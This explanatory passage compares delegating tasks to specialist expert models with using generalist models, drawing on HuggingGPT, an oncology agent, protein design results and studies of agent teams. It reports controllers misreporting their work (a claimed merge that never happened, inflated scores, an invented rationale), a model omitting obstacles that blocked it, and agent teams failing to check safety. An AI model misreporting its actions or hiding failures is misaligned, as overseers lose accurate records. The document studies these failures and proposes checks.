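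Experts can still help a controller that takes images as input, despite the inequality. A detector's list adds no information to the photograph, just as a calculator adds no information to a sum, but both can make the right answer much easier to reach. A controller that receives both the photograph and the list avoids the bottleneck and still benefits from the expert.

#### Fewer calls

A generalist also needs fewer steps. HuggingGPT's plan for the picture of the girl can take eight calls to the controller and six to experts, while a generalist can describe an existing picture in one call. But much of this overhead is avoidable. Xie and colleagues report that choosing and directing experts took less than 12% of their assistant's total response time.

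### The oncology agent

The best-known result in favour of specialist tools comes from cancer care. Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, used GPT-4 as the controller of an agent that proposes treatment. They wrote 20 fictional patient cases, mostly cancers of the digestive system, and attached real scans and tissue images. They listed 109 points that a good set of answers should contain, such as a particular combination of drugs. The agent supplied 87.2% of these points, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 alone.

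In one case, the agent sent two scans taken at different times to a model that outlines tumours, then used a calculator to find that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14. In another, it used an image model to confirm a suspected mutation from a tissue sample and looked up treatments for that mutation in a database.

Only some of these tools were models:

- MedSAM outlines a chosen region in a medical image.
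- Three vision models estimate from tissue images whether a tumour has mutations in the genes *KRAS* or *BRAF*, or a kind of genetic instability that affects treatment.
- GPT-4 Vision writes reports on scans. It is a generalist, although the agent calls it like an expert.

The other tools were a calculator, Google, PubMed (a medical search engine) and OncoKB (a database of cancer mutations and drugs). The agent also retrieved passages from about 6,800 medical documents before answering.

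GPT-4 alone had none of these tools or documents, so the 57-point gain reflects their combined effect. The baseline could not view the scans, and it had to recall treatment guidelines from training. Ordinary tools can produce large gains by themselves. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (2026), calculators built for specific clinical tasks cut the wrong answers of GPT-based agents from 64% to 4.8%. Ferber and colleagues did not compare the full agent with one that kept the documents, searches and calculator but lost the image models, which would be a fairer test of the expert models.

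The test may also have been easy for the image models, because the three mutation models were trained on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data that also supplied the tissue images in the test cases. There were no reference outlines to compare MedSAM's results with.

The study does measure well how much the controller matters, since even a perfect expert helps little if the controller rarely calls it successfully. GPT-4 successfully made 56 of the 64 required tool calls, or 87.5%. With the same tools, Llama-3 70B completed 39.1% and Mixtral 8x7B 7.8%. Llama also made 62 unnecessary calls that failed, some of them about tumours it had invented.

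Ferber and colleagues emphasize that each tool can be replaced on its own. Hospitals could swap their experimental detector of genetic instability for a clinically validated one without changing the rest of the system. Doctors could inspect each tool's output, and each tool could be validated and approved separately. This suits regulators in the United States and the European Union, who expect a medical device to have one purpose. It is a strong argument for delegating even if a general model eventually matches the tools' accuracy, but approving every tool would not show that the controller uses them safely. Clinicians judged 16 of the 245 statements in the agent's answers to be wrong and another six potentially harmful.

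The study also used only twenty invented cases. According to the review *Precision oncology* (2026), it was still the only study to provide direct evidence for autonomous agents in cancer care.

### The protein designs

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general models designing both the shapes and the amino-acid sequences of proteins by reasoning and writing code. They did this in a field that seems well suited to delegation, where researchers have built specialised models that generate a protein's shape, choose the chain of amino acids that should fold into it, and predict whether it will.

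In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets, while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein shapes.

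That comparison is rough, because success depends heavily on the target. The Japanese site oaoage, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists 18 successes for one target and only one for another. A different set of five targets could have produced a much higher or lower average. General and specialised models also produced the 10.9% together, and without a test of unscreened designs, nobody can tell how much of it came from the specialists' screening.

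In a second experiment, the general models did more of the work. They wrote new sequences for the parts of small antibodies that attach to a target, and 128 of the 182 antibodies (70%) attached. This rate was much higher partly because the starting antibodies already worked, which made the problem easier.

The computer tests also gave mixed results. On MotifBench, which tests the design of proteins around a given fragment, 43.7% of designs by an internal OpenAI model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, but it did far better than the specialist model DiffDock-L at predicting how small molecules fit into proteins (93% against 50%). The general models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, and OpenAI warns that these models may have memorized parts of some benchmarks during training.

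The division of labour here is almost the reverse of HuggingGPT's. The general model did the creative step that a controller would once have delegated, and the expert models did the routine conversion and the checking. This may be a more durable role for expert models, because a general model that produces many plausible designs, most of which fail, benefits greatly from a reliable way to discard the bad ones before anyone pays for a laboratory test.

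### Where each side leads in 2026

Rasheed and colleagues ran the broadest repeat of the 2025 comparison, covering 34 visual abilities. Some of their "reference" models are older generalists. For example, all six generalists beat the reference at finding a described object in a 3D scene, but the reference was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table includes only comparisons with a model built or adapted for the task:

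| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Specialist | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | 89.1 | 78.4 | Generalist |
| Outlining objects | 81.3 | 77.0 | Generalist |
| Locating organs in 3D scans | 73.9 | 59.4 | Generalist |
| Boxing objects in 3D | 17.3 | 16.8 | About equal |
| Finding body poses | 75.2 | 83.6 | Specialist |
| Outlining objects through a video | 84.5 | 91.0 | Specialist |
| Locating findings in chest X-rays | 61.5 | 81.8 | Specialist |
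| Estimating depth (error, lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.44 | Specialist |
| Rebuilding a scene in 3D (error, lower is better) | 1.40 | 0.61 | Specialist |
| Restoring damaged images (decibels) | 17.7 | 30.7 | Specialist |
| Identifying structures in tissue images | 23.8 | 57.1 | Specialist |
| Locating objects in satellite images | 26.4 | 75.5 | Specialist |

Object detection was the standard example of a task for an expert model, but GPT-6 Astra now does it better than the specialist, so a controller built on GPT-6 Astra should never call the detector. Not all general models do this well, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored only 31.1 on the same test. If these scores are read as rough success rates, and a wrong expert again succeeds 6% of the time, a controller built on Fable 5 should call the detector as long as it picks the right expert more than 35% of the time.

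The 13-decibel gap in restoration means that the general system's squared error was roughly 20 times the specialist's. In one dark photograph of a bowling alley, the general system brightened the scene well but turned four pins into five and changed the writing on a banner. The specialist's version stayed faithful to the original. If a user then asked how many pins there were, even a detector that correctly counted the pins in the general system's image would give the wrong answer.

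Tissue images are also what Ferber and colleagues gave to specialised models. In such images, GPT-6 Astra could often find a cell's nucleus but not identify its type. Extensive medical knowledge is evidently not enough for this visual task.

More reasoning narrows some of the gaps between general and specialist models. Rasheed and colleagues found that it brought GPT-6 Astra level with the specialist on 3D object detection, but higher reasoning settings could cost up to 13 times as much as the lowest. Tools added only 4% to 20% to the cost in the tests that used them, which covered counting and reading text. Calling a specialised model helped substantially with satellite images.

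MarrBench shows how much delegation depends on having exactly the right expert. A model built to trace blood vessels in retinal images scored 97.5, while the best general model scored 18.8. The benchmark's rule against programs that read the picture probably widened this gap, since general models can normally use them. But few of the 54 tasks had a specialist so well suited to them. Even when Tang and colleagues picked the best specialised or conventional method for each task with hindsight, the average was 24.6, while Gemini 4 Argon averaged 65.2 across the benchmark. The available specialists were nearly useless for inferring a hidden floor plan or drawing a scene from a new viewpoint.

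The six-task plan for the picture of the girl would therefore look different with GPT-6 Astra as controller. GPT-6 Astra could detect the objects and write the caption itself, but it would still need an image model to draw the girl and a speech model to read the caption aloud. The case for delegating the pose is less clear. The specialist leads by about eight points, so if a wrong expert scores 6%, delegating is worthwhile only if the controller chooses the right model at least 89% of the time. A fixed choice, like the one in HuggingGPT's demonstration program, would meet that requirement if someone had picked the right model in advance.

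## Does delegation make a system easier to oversee?

Delegation makes a system easier to inspect, because ordinary software can record every call to an expert model and every result. But the controller's reply may not match those records. Experiments with teams of agents also suggest that when several agents share a job, they may all fail to check the combined result.

### The case for delegation

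If a generalist model is given the airport photograph and answers "eight", the user has only that answer. HuggingGPT also provides its plan, the name of the detector it used and eight labelled boxes. A user who doubts the count can compare the boxes with the photograph and look for a truck that the detector missed.

A text-only controller is easier to oversee in one respect: although it loses most of the image, everything it receives about the image fits into a few lines that a person can read. A controller that processes the image directly has more information, but the log no longer contains everything that shaped its reply. This part of the case for delegation has weakened since 2023, as controllers have gained the ability to process images.

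The general idea is older than HuggingGPT. Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that very capable AI could take the form of many services with bounded tasks, instead of one agent with wide-ranging goals. A translation service, for example, only has to return a translation, so its operators can limit its resources and test it on that job.

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to language models under the name "expert orchestration". The main parts of the design are judges and routers. Judges are models or other systems that each rate many language models on one quality, such as factual accuracy, legality or bias. Routers use these ratings and the user's preferences to choose from an approved set of models. For a legal question, the system could tell the user that it is calling a legal model with recent case law.

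Unlike most routers, the one Quirke and colleagues describe may also split a request into steps. One model could write the plan, a "supervisor" model could review it, and others could estimate the cost and do the work. The researchers argue that this creates "natural monitoring points" and reduces the "scope of control" of any single model. The operator can replace a model that proves untrustworthy. They also expect narrow models to be easier to test and repair, since each handles fewer kinds of input and a fix in one field can't damage performance in another.

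This is a position paper. The experiments it cites in favour of routing measure quality and cost, but none tests whether people find more mistakes in a delegated system. Six of the ten authors list an affiliation with Martian, a company that builds routers.

The argument about scope of control applies better to the experts than to the controller. A captioning model can do little harm beyond writing a bad caption, but HuggingGPT's controller makes the plan, chooses most of the models and writes the reply, and limiting the experts does not reduce that control.

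Judges also help less if they make the same mistakes. Quirke and colleagues appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority of independent judges, each right more often than not, is more reliable than one judge. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and always err together, their majority is also right only 80% of the time, so the second and third judges add nothing. Quirke and colleagues accept that many specialised models will derive from the same foundation models, which makes shared errors likely.

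### Three records of the same request

A HuggingGPT request leaves three kinds of record, and they differ in how much they can prove:

| Record | Written by | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution log | The software | Which models ran, on which inputs, and what they returned | That the results are right |
| Reason for a choice | Usually the controller | What the controller wrote about the choice | That the reason led to the choice |
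| Final reply | The controller | What the user read | That the events in it took place |

#### The final reply

Shen and colleagues print the plan, the results and the reply for several requests, and the three do not always match. When asked for a dubbed video of an astronaut, the system produced only a video and a separate recording, but it replied, "I combined the video and audio to generate the dubbed video."

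The same reply lists the speech model as `facebook/tts_transformer-es-css10`. "Es" is the usual code for Spanish, but the text was in English. Someone who knows these codes could spot the poor choice from the name, while most users would have to play the recording to notice it.

The reply about the tiger photograph has several errors. It gives 77.8% confidence that the animal is lying down, but in the log that answer scores 0.739, below "sitting" at 0.829. (The two scores add up to more than 1, so neither is an ordinary probability.) The reply also refers to a picture with a predicted box, although no object detector ran, and leaves out the caption that called the animal a zebra.

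Some errors make the results look more certain than they were. In the zoo picture, the detector gave one of the two giraffes a score of 0.969, but the reply reports 0.998 for both. If these scores were probabilities of being correct, the reply would understate the chance that this detection was wrong by a factor of about 15.

The controller can also describe an expert wrongly. In the reply about the dogs, it describes the object detector as trained on "COCO panoptic segmentation", although for the airport photograph it had described the same detector as trained on an object-detection dataset. The error probably comes from mixing up the detector with the segmentation model in the same plan, whose name ends in "panoptic". The dog reply also misquotes the question for the visual question-answering model. The question in the plan was "describe this image in detail", but the reply gives it as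 "what are in the image?"

A simple program could catch many of these errors by comparing each file name, score and task in the reply with the log. Better still, the software could report what ran, leaving the controller only to answer the user's question. HuggingGPT instead prompts the controller to do both when it writes the reply.

#### The reasons

A written reason is weak evidence of why the controller made a choice. In the airport reply, the controller writes that it chose its captioning model partly because the model "works better in this case". The system had run no other captioning model on the photograph, so the controller had no results to compare.

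The best way to test a controller's stated reason for choosing a model is to change the fact it cites and see whether the choice changes. The Lancaster group in effect did this by hiding the models' likes, which changed the controller's choice for captions but not for visual questions. This supports the reasons that cited likes for captions, but citing likes for visual questions would have been incomplete at best.

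#### The log

The log is the most reliable of the three if the software writes it automatically and nobody edits it. The published examples don't meet that condition, since the dog photograph's log contains boxes copied from the airport photograph. The people who prepared the examples may therefore have introduced some of the mismatches above, so the examples can't show how often the controller misreports its work.

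A useful log also has to record what ran, because HuggingGPT's demonstration program can change the dependencies and inputs in the controller's plan. A log of only the original plan would omit these changes.

### Obstacles that the reply leaves out

Newer controllers can have a similar reporting problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests these models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

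Failing to report a failed step is particularly misleading in a delegated system, because a later expert may produce a plausible result from the wrong input, such as a recording that describes the boy's pose instead of the girl. The software already has the error message, so it can display the failure even if the controller doesn't mention it.

### Who checks the whole?

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the teams met business goals better but were less aligned. Its lead author is not the Shen of HuggingGPT. A follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), studied how sharing a job among agents affects safety.

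In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and every missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average.

The goals conflict. Among 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. If the program treats $n$ of the 100, the average cost in dollars is

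$$\frac{4000n + 500(100-n)}{100} = 500 + 35n,$$

so the budget covers at most 14 treatments. Even a perfect program could catch only half the cases within the budget, and the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager agent split the job into eight parts and gave each to a coder agent. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's programs detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing about 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, five for Opus 4.1, and one for Sonnet 4.6.

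#### Why the teams did worse

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and note whether any agent tested the complete program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three were rarer in teams than with a single agent, even though any of a team's nine agents could have run the test.

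They then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the basic team remained after accounting for these three behaviours. The figures are percentage points of sepsis cases caught, across all five models:

| Arrangement | Advantage over basic team | Advantage that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
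| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. This seems to have worked mainly by getting someone to test and fix the program. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, had little effect on testing and fixing. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the agents more cautious within their own parts. The combination was the most reliable arrangement. The group chat's average gain was not statistically significant.

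The analysis is suggestive but doesn't prove the cause. Sonnet saw each run's final result before reading the transcripts, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The experiment also treats the single agent's balance between lives and money as the target, without showing that this balance is right.

Results from a second task were less clear. Agents built a program to recommend 50 of 90 news articles, with the goals of attracting views and keeping misinformation to at most 5%. Half of the 90 articles were misinformation, so any list of 50 had to contain at least 10%, and the safety goal was impossible even without the goal of attracting views. Teams still recommended more misinformation than single agents, but here Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility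 consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

#### What this means for a controller

Unlike these coders, who could run the whole program and notice that it sent sick patients home, HuggingGPT's experts have no information about the user's aim. A captioning model, for example, just receives a picture and returns a sentence. The experts therefore can't share responsibility for the result, and only the controller can detect a problem.

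The experiment also raises doubts about whether checks between steps are enough. Srinivasan and colleagues tried having separate reviewers, other coders or the manager review each coder's work. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. This favours giving a HuggingGPT-style system a final check that covers the request, all the results and the draft reply, and that can rerun a step or withhold the reply. Nobody has tested such a check on HuggingGPT itself, and the experiment's results come only from Claude models.

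A rule in the software may also work better than a request in the prompt. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that each served a different user but shared a resource, such as the money for a group food order. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task. A delegated system could similarly withhold a reply until a program had compared it with the log.

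### Models from other companies and strangers

A delegated system often relies on models that its builders did not make. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, points out that a main agent may send subtasks to agents built by different companies. She argues that the liability rules now under development assume a single agent. If a detector misses a tumour and the controller reports a clear scan, the log can help establish which component made the mistake, but not whether the detector's developer, the controller's developer or the company that combined them should pay.

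Builders often don't know what data an expert model was trained on, since most of the sentiment-model cards described earlier omit it. This makes test results hard to interpret, because a model may do well due to having trained on the test examples, or on examples from the same collection, as with the oncology agent's mutation models.

An expert model can also change while keeping its name. Developers can upload new files to a model's page on the Hub, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it. HuggingGPT's local and cloud copies of a model could also be different versions. A log that records only the model's name would therefore not identify the files that produced the answer.

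Loading a model can itself be dangerous. Some models come as pickle files, a Python format that can run hidden commands when opened. The newer safetensors format stores the model's numbers and their labels without executable code. But even with safetensors, some models need their developer's own Python code, which someone should read before it runs.

#### Practical precautions

Builders can reduce several of these risks by choosing a few models for each type of task, checking their files and letting the controller choose only from this approved list. A short list also makes it practical to test models in combination, which matters because two good models may work badly together. In the plan for the picture of the girl, the demonstration program lets the controller choose models for four tasks. Ten candidates for each task would give $10^4 = 10{,}000$ combinations, compared with $2^4 = 16$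 if each task had two approved models.

Requiring approval for new expert models reduces the openness that made HuggingGPT attractive. Each approved model also needs a fixed version, which the software can enforce by storing the exact files or requesting a particular revision from the Hub. Otherwise the system may run different files from the ones that were approved. Fixed versions don't include later corrections, so the builders have to test updates and adopt them deliberately.

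Those tests should come from someone other than the model's developer, use examples like the system's real requests, and cover the complete system as well as each expert.

Users can check some of the work themselves if the system shows them the expert models' raw results. For the airport photograph, it could display the detector's boxes on the picture alongside the answer of eight, so that users could easily spot a truck the detector missed. The same display is less useful for a chest X-ray, because most patients can't tell whether the model has marked the right spot.
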